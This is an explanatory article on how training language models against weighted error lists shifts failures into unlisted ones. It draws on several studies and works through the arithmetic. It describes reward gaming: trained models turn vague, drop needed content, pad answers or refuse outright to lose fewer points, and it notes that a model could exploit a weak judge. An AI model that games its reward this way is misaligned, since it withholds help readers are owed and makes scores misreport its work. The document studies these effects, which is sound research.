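# How training against listed errors shifts failures into unlisted or lightly weighted ones

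## How a list of errors becomes a reward, and why errors shift

Developers often train large language models to make fewer mistakes in long answers. One common method starts from an error typology, a list of error types such as false statements, irrelevant passages and missing information, often with a weight for how serious each one is. People or other models mark answers against the list, and training pushes the model towards answers that lose fewer points. This can lead to error shifting, in which the penalized errors become rarer while others become more common because the list omits them or barely penalizes them. For instance, answers may become vague, drop content that the reader needed, or fill up with true statements that do not address the question.

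Errors can shift even when every mark is correct, because the score covers only the errors on the list and the reader cares about more than those.

### From marks to a reward

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so marking begins by splitting it into pieces. Some methods split it by sentence or clause. Others extract claims, which are single checkable statements. For example, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1911" contains two claims. A judge then checks each piece. The judge is usually a model that reads an answer and gives a verdict or score, but human annotators can do the same work, and their marks are often used to train the judge model.

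Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, went through the whole process. They showed crowd workers answers that a small language model had written from supplied passages. The workers highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, highlighted incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted what the answer as a whole had left out. Two workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. From the marks the researchers trained three judges, one per error type. The relevance judge gives a clause +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one, the factual judge does the same for each sentence, and the completeness judge gives the whole answer one score. Multiplied by weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 and added up, these verdicts make the reward,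 which is the number that training pushes the model to increase. (The same study also switched off one judge at a time, with large effects on the other error types.)

Stripped to its deductions, a reward of this kind has the form

$$R(y) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i(y)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $n_i(y)$ is the number of errors of type $i$ in it, and $w_i$ is the weight of that type. The usual name for such a sum of weighted verdicts is additive scoring. An error type that is missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, which is the same as listing it with a weight of zero. An answer with ten unlisted errors earns exactly as much as an answer with none. Real rewards carry extra terms. Wu and colleagues' version also adds points for every clean clause and sentence, so length earns something of its own.

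Tradition partly determines what an error typology leaves out. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, reviewed earlier typologies and found almost complete agreement at the top level, where content errors are divided into omission, addition and substitution. A vague sentence fits that scheme badly, because it states nothing false and does mention the topic. Some newer training replaces the general typology with a rubric, a weighted checklist written for one prompt. Rubrics for medical and scientific questions often give points for including things, which shifts the incentive toward including more.

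Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn a higher reward. The model writes answers to a prompt, choosing each word partly at random, and the judges score them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats many times. Wu and colleagues used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this training. The cycle doesn't take into account why an answer scored well, so it reinforces an answer that loses no points because it states hardly any facts as much as one that loses none because its facts are right.

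### Weights in practice: machine translation

Translation has an unusually well-documented set of unequal error weights, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the official formula, which multiplies the number of errors of each type and severity by a severity multiplier and a type weight, then adds the results. The default severity multipliers are 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Users choose the error types that suit their project and set the type weights. They might weight accuracy above style for a legal translation, and style above accuracy for an advertisement.

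Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted the scheme for a large study in which professional translators marked the output of ten sources, including human translators, in each of two language pairs. A major error counts for 5 penalty points, a minor error for 1, and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. A segment so garbled that its errors can't be separated counts for 25. To choose the weight for major errors, the researchers tried values from 1 to 10 and kept the one that best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell the systems apart. That is a sensible way to build a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much each error harms a reader. If the points are then used as a training signal, removing one major error makes up for as many as fifty new minor punctuation errors.

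Marking weights have been used in training. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on stored translations already marked with MQM errors. They used the weights 0.1, 1 and 5 to set how strongly training penalized each marked error, and cut the weight for a garbled segment from 25 to 5. Although their method was not reinforcement learning, it turned a marking scheme into a training signal in the same way.

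### A worked example

Suppose a model is 60% sure of a claim that the reader needs. It can state the claim, leave it out, or word it so vaguely that nobody could call it false. Under the typology, the penalty is 1 for a false claim, 0.2 for an omission and 0 for vagueness. The actual harm to the reader is 1, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively.

| Choice | Expected penalty under the typology | Expected cost to the reader |
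|---|---|---|
| State the claim | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Leave it out | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Word it vaguely | 0 | 0.5 |

The plain statement serves the reader best but earns the lowest reward. If a model switches from stating ten such claims plainly to blurring them all, its expected penalty falls from 4 to 0. An evaluation using the same typology would show perfect improvement, even though the reader's loss rises from 4 to 5.

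The choice between stating and dropping a claim follows a simple rule. Let $p$ be the model's confidence, $w_F$ the weight of a false claim and $w_O$ the weight of an omission. Stating the claim costs $(1-p)\,w_F$ on average, and dropping it costs $w_O$. Dropping is therefore cheaper when $(1-p)\,w_F > w_O$, that is, when

$$p < 1 - \frac{w_O}{w_F}$$

The cut-off is 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8 under the typology and 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4 under the reader's weights. Training therefore favours dropping claims with a confidence between 40% and 80%, although the reader would rather have them than a gap. The same rule applies to vague wording, with its own weight in place of $w_O$. The cut-off is then 1 under the typology and 0.5 for the reader, so training favours vague wording over a plain statement at any confidence short of certainty.

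Partly repairing the list can leave the reader worse off. Suppose someone adds vagueness with a penalty of 0.5, which matches its true harm to the reader, but leaves the penalty for omission at 0.2. At 60% confidence, dropping the claim now carries the lowest penalty, but it does the reader 0.6 of harm, compared with 0.5 for the vague wording.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to short factual questions. It proposes telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the cut-off $t$. With a cut-off of 0.8, a mistake loses 4 points. The proposal responds to the opposite problem, too much guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveys grade mainly right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores no better than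 a mistake. In the terms of the rule above, omission then weighs as much as falsehood, so the cut-off drops to zero and a guess is never worse than silence. Raising the omission weight from low to high therefore shifts the model's failures from silence to bluffing.

The rule sets an incentive, but training may not fully produce the behaviour it rewards. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores answers with a similar threshold. At 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing. The paper points out that such a rule does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of being right. An overconfident model will keep stating claims when the reward favours abstaining. Reinforcement learning also works only on wording that the model already produces occasionally, so it cannot reinforce hedging if the model never hedges.

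### The economics of partial measurement

Economists worked out the underlying problem for human employees long ago. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills tested. Factory piece rates raise the same worry, since quality is often harder to measure than volume.

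In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. Effort has a private cost to the worker, and the wage rises with whatever the employer can measure. If the cost depends only on total effort, the worker moves effort to whichever task pays more for it. A task that nobody can measure pays nothing, so it gets no effort once another task pays something. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if a good measure of the other task exists. They give the example of home remodelling, where a bonus for finishing on time would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy and detail. The proof assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus. The effect can also reverse when effort on one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then helps the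 unmeasured one too.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the argument to AI. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Focusing narrowly on the rewarded goals may make the car less accommodating. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned this into a theorem. They assume a fixed budget of effort and an evaluation that measures only some dimensions of quality. In their model, behaviour follows a blend of the reward's weights and the true weights, so every unmeasured dimension gets at most the ideal amount of effort, and normally less. They leave experiments to future work, so the result rests entirely on the model's assumptions.

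A measured dimension can get too much effort even when its weight in the reward is below its true weight. Wang and Huang also state that such a dimension always gets too little, which is wrong as a general claim. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, but one is unmeasured and the other is rewarded at half its true weight. If behaviour follows the reward and the true weights in equal parts, and quality grows with the square root of effort, the measured dimension receives 69% of the effort, where the ideal is 50%. With a fixed budget, whether a type of error gets too much or too little effort depends on how its ratio of reward weight to actual harm compares with the ratios of the other types. In the worked example the ratio is 1 for falsehood, one third for omission and 0 for vagueness, and the incentive is to replace high-ratio errors with low-ratio ones.

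The analogy with employees holds where something scarce must be allocated among competing uses and the measure covers only some of them. Answers have limited length, and each uncertain claim can be stated plainly, stated vaguely or left out, but only one of these. Other parts of the economic model carry over less well. A language model has no aversion to effort or to risky pay, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed-wage result doesn't depend on risk aversion. The worked example has no effort budget, and the reward favors vagueness there because vagueness isn't penalized, whether or not it takes less work. The fixed wage translates poorly as a remedy, since it would mean not training against falsehood. A penalty for drifting from the starting model is a milder version, as it limits how far any incentive can move the model.

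Tasks can be complementary for models too. A model that learns to read its source passages more closely could become both more accurate and more complete, and Wang and Huang concede that their effect is weaker when dimensions are correlated. The theory gives a reason to expect errors to shift, but experiments are needed to show whether they do in a given case, and by how much.

### Telling error shifting from its look-alikes

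Readers would accept some exchanges of one error for another. If the model's confidence in the worked example were 30%, stating the claim would harm the reader by 0.7 and vague wording by 0.5, so the reader would also prefer vague wording. Shifting is harmful only when the weights don't match how much each error harms the reader, which varies between readers. Wu and colleagues describe changing their weights as a way to customize answers, making them shorter or longer for people with different needs. Someone who wanted a one-line answer loses little if the background is left out.

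A judge can also misapply a criterion that is on the list. In Wu and colleagues' study, the relevance judge assessed 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the factual judge 77.8% of sentences. The completeness judge picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. Many of the factual judge's mistakes were on sentences that heavily rephrased the source instead of copying it. A model could raise its reward by producing the false sentences that such a judge misses. These errors have a proper weight but go uncounted, so the remedy is a better judge rather than the different list or weights that error shifting calls for.

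Some annotation rules let one error hide another. Wu and colleagues told workers to check facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, and left clauses with only a relevance error out of the factual error rate. If a false statement also became irrelevant, the count of factual errors could fall without any gain in truthfulness. Freitag and colleagues had translators record at most five errors per segment, and only the most severe one where several fell on the same stretch of text. If translators marked a segment as garbled, they recorded no other errors in it. Under such rules, a sixth major error adds no penalty, and an apparent change in the mix of errors may come from the marking alone.

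A test for error shifting has to rule these out. It runs the starting model and the trained model on the same prompts, and scores listed and unlisted errors in the same outputs. The scoring should check each error type separately, so that marking one error doesn't hide another, and should not rely on the judge that supplied the reward. If errors have shifted, the listed ones will fall while the unlisted or lightly weighted ones rise. If the new count shows no fall in the listed errors, the problem is more likely to be the training judge.

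The other half of the test is a rubric-free comparison, in which a judge chooses between the two models' answers without seeing a checklist or knowing which model wrote which. A preference for the starting model means that training did readers more harm than good, while a preference for the trained model suggests that readers would accept the trade-off. The judge can also object to anything, including errors nobody thought to count. But the comparison is noisy. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other less on whole answers than on specific errors, and a judge trained on their overall preferences predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small preference either way therefore needs many pairs of answers to support it.

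## Three error types in question answering, with one removed at a time

In 2023, Wu and colleagues directly tested the effect of listing an error type. They removed one type at a time from the list, trained the model again, and counted every type of error in the new answers. Their model is tiny by current standards, but the results are easy to interpret because only the reward changes from one version to the next.

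### The questions, the model and the judges

The questions are factual but ambiguous. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", for instance, has two correct answers, because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. A good answer names both and explains why there are two. Human-written answers average about 65 words. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain material for an answer, so the model mostly has to select and combine information rather than recall it. The researchers used 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for the final test.

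The researchers first trained T5-large, an older Google model with about 770 million parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers to get the starting model. Fifteen crowd workers who had passed a qualifying task then marked its answers to the other 2,853 training questions and the development questions. They found information missing from 75% of the answers. Of the errors they highlighted in the text, 76% were irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and 24% were factual.

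Of the three judges trained on these marks, the relevance judge scores clauses (the pieces of a sentence between commas or semicolons) and receives the question and answer but not the passages. The factual judge scores sentences and receives the passages too. The completeness judge learned from pairs of answers in which one left out less than the other, so its training did little to teach it to penalize extra material. The researchers chose the weights (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality, 0.3 for completeness) by fixing the factuality weight, trying values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two, and keeping a combination under which all three scores rose during training.

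The marking instructions made relevance and completeness conflict. Workers had a human-written answer for reference. Background that appeared in both that answer and the passages was crucial, and omitting it counted as missing information. Including any other background counted as irrelevant information. Hardly any background was therefore optional, so a model uncertain about a detail risked a penalty by either including or omitting it.

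### Removing one judge

The researchers trained one version with all three judges and three more, each with a different judge switched off. They still used the missing judge to score the finished model. In the table, the relevance score is the share of clauses that the judge marked as free of error, and the factuality score is the same measure for sentences. The completeness score has no natural zero, so it is useful only for comparing models. All figures are for the development questions.

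| Version | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three judges | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance judge | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factual judge | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness judge | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance judge, answers grew from 102 to 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 200, as the model copied large parts of the passages. A sentence gained 0.5 if the factual judge passed it and lost 0.5 if not, so at a pass rate of 77.1%, each added sentence raised the reward by an average of 0.5 × (0.771 − 0.229), or about 0.27. With the relevance judge on, the average clause in these answers would have lost 0.3 × (0.751 − 0.249), or about 0.15, so adding a sentence of two such clauses would have lowered the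 reward. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model, only the relevance judge discouraged padding.

Removing the factual judge had the opposite effect on length. The model tended to answer directly, without drawing on the passages, and made up a good deal. Its factuality score fell from 0.825 to 0.640, below the starting model's 0.735, while its relevance score was the highest of any version. Completeness also dropped below the starting level, even though the completeness judge was still in use. The model no longer got any reward for accurate background sentences, and the relevance judge still penalized many of them.

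Without the completeness judge, the researchers found the answers concise and factual but missing some relevant information. The completeness score was still higher than the starting model's, at 0.123 compared with 0.065. Training on only the other two error types therefore improved completeness less than it could have, but didn't make omissions more common than before. This version isn't strictly a case of error shifting, though the versions without the relevance judge and without the factual judge are.

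One of the researchers' example questions is how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The passages give only a total for the whole disaster, about $2 billion, which includes compensation, towing and scrapping. With all judges on, the model described the accident and explained what the total covered. Without the relevance judge, it recounted the salvage operation and gave the total twice. Without the factual judge, it wrote one sentence giving $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship, which the passages don't support. Without the completeness judge, it reported the total correctly but left out the accident. That answer also gave the ship the delivery date of a sister ship, the *Costa Pacifica*, but the researchers' comment mentions only the missing background.

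### Changing the weight on relevance

Developers rarely forget an error type as basic as irrelevance, but they are more likely to list it and misjudge its weight. A second experiment shows that a small misjudgement is enough to shift failures. The researchers kept all three judges on and changed only the relevance weight. These scores are for the test questions, where the starting model's completeness is −0.053, so they don't match those in the previous table.

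| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | not given |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |

Raising the weight of the irrelevance penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened the answers by a quarter and lowered the completeness score from 0.139 to −0.231. That is below its level before training, even though the reward still included completeness at the same weight. This is the study's clearest case of a penalty for irrelevance causing omissions.

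The completeness scale has no units, but the human evaluation helps show how large the drop is. At a relevance weight of 0.3, training raised completeness by 0.192 over the starting model. Annotators who compared the two models' answers found the trained model's more complete in 23% of cases, less complete in 11.5%, and equally complete in the rest. At a weight of 0.4, completeness fell 0.178 below the starting model, a drop nearly as large as the gain at 0.3. If the judge's scale is at least roughly consistent, readers would notice the loss in a minority of answers.

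Such a small change in weight can matter because the relevance reward applies many times in each answer, while the completeness reward applies only once. An accurate background sentence with two clauses, both rejected by the relevance judge, earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses twice the relevance weight. Its net reward is +0.1 at a weight of 0.2, −0.1 at 0.3 and −0.3 at 0.4, before any effect on completeness. The full drop in the completeness reward, from 0.139 to −0.231, lowered the total reward by 0.3 × 0.37, or 0.11 points per answer, whereas deleting a single rejected clause raised it by 0.4. Relevance therefore had more influence than completeness even in the main version, where their weights were equal.

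Lowering the weight to 0.2 moved errors the other way. The share of clauses that passed the relevance judge fell from the starting model's 0.513 to 0.425, while factuality and completeness rose. Some of the rise in factuality may come from added background diluting the errors. Wu and colleagues observed that more than 80% of the factual errors humans marked were in direct answers to the question, where the model had made something up or picked the wrong name from a passage. Background copied from the passages was much less likely to contain errors. Factuality is the share of sentences without factual errors, so an answer with one false sentence in three scores 67%. Adding two accurate background sentences raises the score to 80% without correcting the false one.

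Relevance and completeness also moved in opposite directions within a single training run. With all three judges in use, relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Factuality rose throughout. A developer who stopped training early would have had a different mix of errors from the same reward.

### How far to trust the scores

The judges that supplied the reward also produced the scores in both tables, and they were right only about 70 to 78% of the time. The factual judge scored 77.8%, but 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so a judge that passed everything would be right about 68% of the time on similar text. The relevance judge was weakest on background information, which is what the weight experiment adds and removes. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 clauses on which it disagreed with the human mark,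 and all 20 were background information. Some of the background that a higher relevance weight removed from the answers was therefore probably useful.

High scores are less trustworthy than low ones, because training pushes a model towards whatever its judges wrongly accept. Length and ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with the human-written answers, don't depend on the judges. Length changed as much as the scores would suggest. ROUGE fell from 43.1 for the starting model to 38.5 for the model trained without the relevance judge, so there is good evidence that copying passages made the answers worse. But on the test questions, the model trained with a relevance weight of 0.4 had a ROUGE score of 49.0, the same as the starting model, so the evidence that its short answers were worse comes mainly from the completeness judge.

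Another gap arises because workers were told not to check irrelevant text for factual errors. This exempted a lot of text, since 7,379 of the 15,438 clauses in the relevance judge's training data contained a relevance error. The researchers sensibly left sentences with only a relevance error out of the factual judge's training, because nobody knew whether their facts were right. But the version trained without the relevance judge produced mostly irrelevant text, which the factual judge had not been trained to assess. That version's factuality score of 0.771 is therefore one of the least reliable numbers in the study, and its text could contain more or fewer false statements than the score implies.

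Human annotators evaluated only the version with the standard weights, on 200 test questions. Compared with the starting model, they found fewer factual errors, more complete answers, and little or no change in irrelevance. So training against a list of errors doesn't have to shift them among the listed types if someone has tuned the weights while watching all the scores. For the altered weights, the researchers read 30 examples themselves, and 24 followed the pattern in the table. Nobody asked annotators whether they preferred the short, medium or long answers as a whole, so the study doesn't show which weighting served readers best.

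The human evaluation also included a model trained on the annotators' overall preferences between answers rather than on a list of errors. It made far fewer factual errors than the starting model but more errors of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Errors can evidently also shift when a model is trained on overall preferences.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most accurate judges did not train the best models. The study used the same questions, three sizes of T5 and judges of varying quality, with factual judges ranging from 64% to 77% accuracy. Moderately accurate judges produced the highest-scoring models, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting with the more accurate ones. However, the supposedly independent judges that scored the models have exactly the accuracies that Wu and colleagues reported for theirs, so they are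 presumably the same judges. A judge that gets about 30% of clauses wrong is unreliable for deciding which of two models writes more relevant answers, so the result may be due as much to the scoring as to the training.

### Customization, and later work on the same data

Wu and colleagues presented the weight experiment as customization, not as a warning. Their example is a question about when the French joined the American revolutionaries. In all three versions of the answer, French involvement begins in 1775 and a treaty of alliance follows in 1778. The longer two also include Britain's subsequent declaration of war on France, and the longest includes the names of the treaties.

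It is fair to call this customization when the user chooses the weight and knows what it will remove. The term fits less well when a developer raises the relevance weight to get rid of padding and checks only whether the padding is gone, even though the model is the same.

Most later work with this dataset has pursued customization. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) paired each error type with overall human preference and trained models on several mixtures of the two, using stored answers and no reinforcement learning. Specializing in relevance, factuality or completeness did not significantly lower the overall preference score, which suggests that readers may lose little when a model concentrates on one error type. But every mixture gave overall preference at least a tenth of the weight, so no model was trained on an error type alone. The preference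 score also came from a judge fitted to the same preference data used to train the models, and Wu and colleagues had already found such preferences hard to predict.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, mapped the pairwise trade-offs among factuality, relevance and completeness, changing the weights in steps of 0.1. Their method trains a few models on different mixtures of the rewards, then blends the models' parameters to match the weights a user asks for. They regard the conflict between relevance and completeness as inherent, because a complete answer will probably include something irrelevant and a strictly relevant one may be too narrow.

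Their results also show that some of the apparent conflict comes from the training process. A model trained on the factual judge alone had a lower factuality score than one trained on a mixture that favoured factuality. With a single judge, the model drifted quickly from its starting point and hit the limit at which training stops. Xie and colleagues suggest that using several judges offsets the mistakes of each. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' first table, where factuality was highest with all three judges on. Adding a missing error type to the list can therefore reduce errors of the types already there. The evidence comes from the judges themselves, plus a GPT-4 comparison for the pairing of factuality with relevance, and no human evaluated the answers. A follow-up, *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), extends the control to text generation, using a second blended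 model to adjust the probabilities of the next word to suit the user's weights.

*ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared training on Wu and colleagues' factuality reward model with training on a large reward model from outside the dataset that rates answers as a whole. Training on the factuality reward alone produced answers averaging 117 tokens, against 88 for the overall rating alone. The arithmetic above predicts this, since a reward for each accurate sentence encourages more sentences. The longer answers scored slightly higher on factuality (0.752 against 0.736) but lower on the overall rating (0.538 against 0.608).

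Training for factuality made the answers score worse on the overall rating. Yet when Lai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose between the two models' answers, it chose the factuality-trained model's in 56% of the pairs where its choice was consistent. Both comparisons may be biased, because the other model was trained with the overall rating as its reward, and GPT-3.5 may have favored longer answers.

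## Factuality rewards that produce shorter answers and refusals

Wu and colleagues trained against three error types at once. Much of the later work on long answers focuses on false claims, which a model can reduce by claiming less. Early training against false claims shortened some answers but not others, while some later versions cut the number of claims by half or more.

### Training on factual precision in 2023 and 2024

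*FActScore* (2023) introduced the standard measure of factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. An answer with one correct claim scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty correct claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim is more likely to be correct than the average of those already there. A model can therefore raise its expected score by dropping its less reliable claims until only the surest is left. The measure also skips any prompt that the model declines to answer. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can score higher by abstaining too often or stating fewer facts.

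Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used this measure as a training signal. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them by their share of supported claims, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. In biographies written by Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1 per answer and incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. A variant that scored claims by a model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia removed about as many errors, but correct claims fell to 11.3. With the older Llama-1, biographies shrank under both methods, from about 26 claims to 19 with Wikipedia scoring and 14 with confidence scoring. Wikipedia scoring did not reduce the average number of correct claims, but confidence scoring cut it from 13.8 to 10.6.

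Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, applied factuality training to general instructions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. When they trained only on factuality preferences, incorrect claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 23.9 and correct ones from 21.1 to 19.8. The resulting model won only 40.8% of helpfulness comparisons against a version trained to follow instructions. Their full method used both kinds of preference, limiting the factuality pairs to prompts that call for facts, and won 51.2%. The original FActScore penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims, but Lin and colleagues left out this penalty because they assumed their helpfulness test would detect answers with too little information.

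Both studies trained a model on its own stored answers, which probably limited how far answers could shrink. Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, so it can keep rewarding shorter ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-ran several methods and found that some of these rewards favor length, format or brevity instead of precision.

### An all-or-nothing reward

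Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, report the clearest case of shrinking answers. The team, from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. A judge checks each claim in a long answer against reference documents. The reward is

$$R = F - 0.2\,T - 0.2\,M$$

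where $F$ is 1 if the documents support every claim and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is 1 for faults such as garbled text. $T$ is the judge's rating of how thin the content is: 1 for an answer that covers the question with nothing extra, 0.5 for one with some further relevant information, and 0 for a rich answer. This rating is part of the stated reward for the main runs, and the team tried two other ways of discouraging thin answers separately. So thinness was on the list of errors from the start, but with a low weight.

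A bare answer that the model is certain of earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A rich answer earns 1 if every claim holds up and 0 if any of them fails. If it has 16 claims, each correct with probability $q$ independently of the others, its expected reward is $q^{16}$. That exceeds 0.8 only when

$$q > 0.8^{1/16} \approx 0.986$$

If each claim is 90% reliable, the expected reward is just 0.19. Even a five-claim answer with the middle rating for thinness needs about 97.9% reliability per claim to beat the bare answer.

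Errors in real answers tend to cluster, because a model knows some subjects much better than others. On LongFact, a set of open questions on many topics, Qwen3-4B's answers before training averaged 22.6 claims, of which 89.9% were correct. If errors were independent, about 9% of such answers would contain no error, but 38% did. Assuming independence therefore overstates the pressure to be brief, though a 38% chance of earning 1 is still worth less than half as much as a guaranteed 0.8.

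A plain refusal like "I don't know" should also score about 0.8, because the judge is instructed to pass any sentence that needs no fact-check, such as a disclaimer. Wang and colleagues had also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which left the small deduction for thin answers as the main pressure against refusing.

### What happened to the answers

The team tested the models on biographies from the FActScore set, on LongFact, and on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. The table compares the starting models with versions trained only on the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The last two columns come from multiplying the first two.

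| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 7.1 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |
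| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 19.7 → 14.4 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 12.1 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

Factual precision rose in every case, but the loss of supported claims varied widely. On biographies, Qwen3-4B dropped more than four unsupported claims for each supported one it lost, while on LongFact it lost about five supported claims for each unsupported one it dropped. The biography and LongFact tests used only 100 prompts each, but a different model from the training judge checked the claims, with access to a search engine. The FACTS Grounding figures are less trustworthy because they come from the training judge.

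In another version of the training, the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. Supported claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies rose from 4.8 to 6.1, and unsupported ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. MiMo-7B's supported claims still fell, to 3.1, so checking the summary did not prevent that loss in every model.

Some of the shrinkage came from outright refusals. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography questions and MiMo about 20%. If refusals contain no claims, Qwen3-4B's other answers averaged about 7.4 claims, so the answers it did give were also much shorter.

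The headline measure is the share of answers with no false claim, so a refusal that makes no claims counts as correct. Qwen3-4B's score on biographies rose from 5% to 44%, and refusals could account for most of the increase. MiMo's score rose from 1% to 21.2%. If its 20% refusal rate applies to this version, refusals could account for nearly all of that increase.

### Caution comes before knowledge

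Wang and colleagues also trained on short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a mistake. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's confidence is above 10%. On TriviaQA, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell steeply within the first 40 training steps. Its accuracy barely changed at first and rose only after the error rate had levelled off. This makes sense because one stock refusal can replace thousands of different mistakes, whereas each correct answer depends on a particular fact.

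The caution was also superficial in one respect, because the model had learned to refuse when instructed to, which is less useful than learning to recognize what it doesn't know. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When every test prompt omitted that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

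### Did the missing content matter?

A count of lost claims doesn't show whether the reader needed them, so members of the same group tested this in a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a rubric of key points for each question and trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The reward was 1 if every sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank so sharply within a few steps that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

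On questions about a supplied document, coverage of the key points (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.60 to 0.43 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.62 to 0.42 for the DeepSeek model. Training had removed material readers needed, along with any padding. The DeepSeek model's coverage also fell on LongFact and on biographies written with a source article available, while Qwen3-4B's hardly changed.

Qwen3-4B's overall average fell from 0.459 to 0.334, which overstates the damage. Most of the drop comes from biographies written without a source, where every trained version scored below 0.05, even one rewarded only for coverage. The reward for supported sentences can't explain that part of the drop, which may come from a difference in how the researchers tested the starting model.

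### Paying for more content

In the 2025 study, answers shrank even when the reward included the judge's rating of how thin they were. Wang and colleagues then tried two replacements for that rating. One gave a bonus when a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found the new answer more informative than the starting model's answer to the same prompt. This did not raise the number of claims much. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter new answers, despite its instructions, because the starting model's answers contained so many falsehoods.

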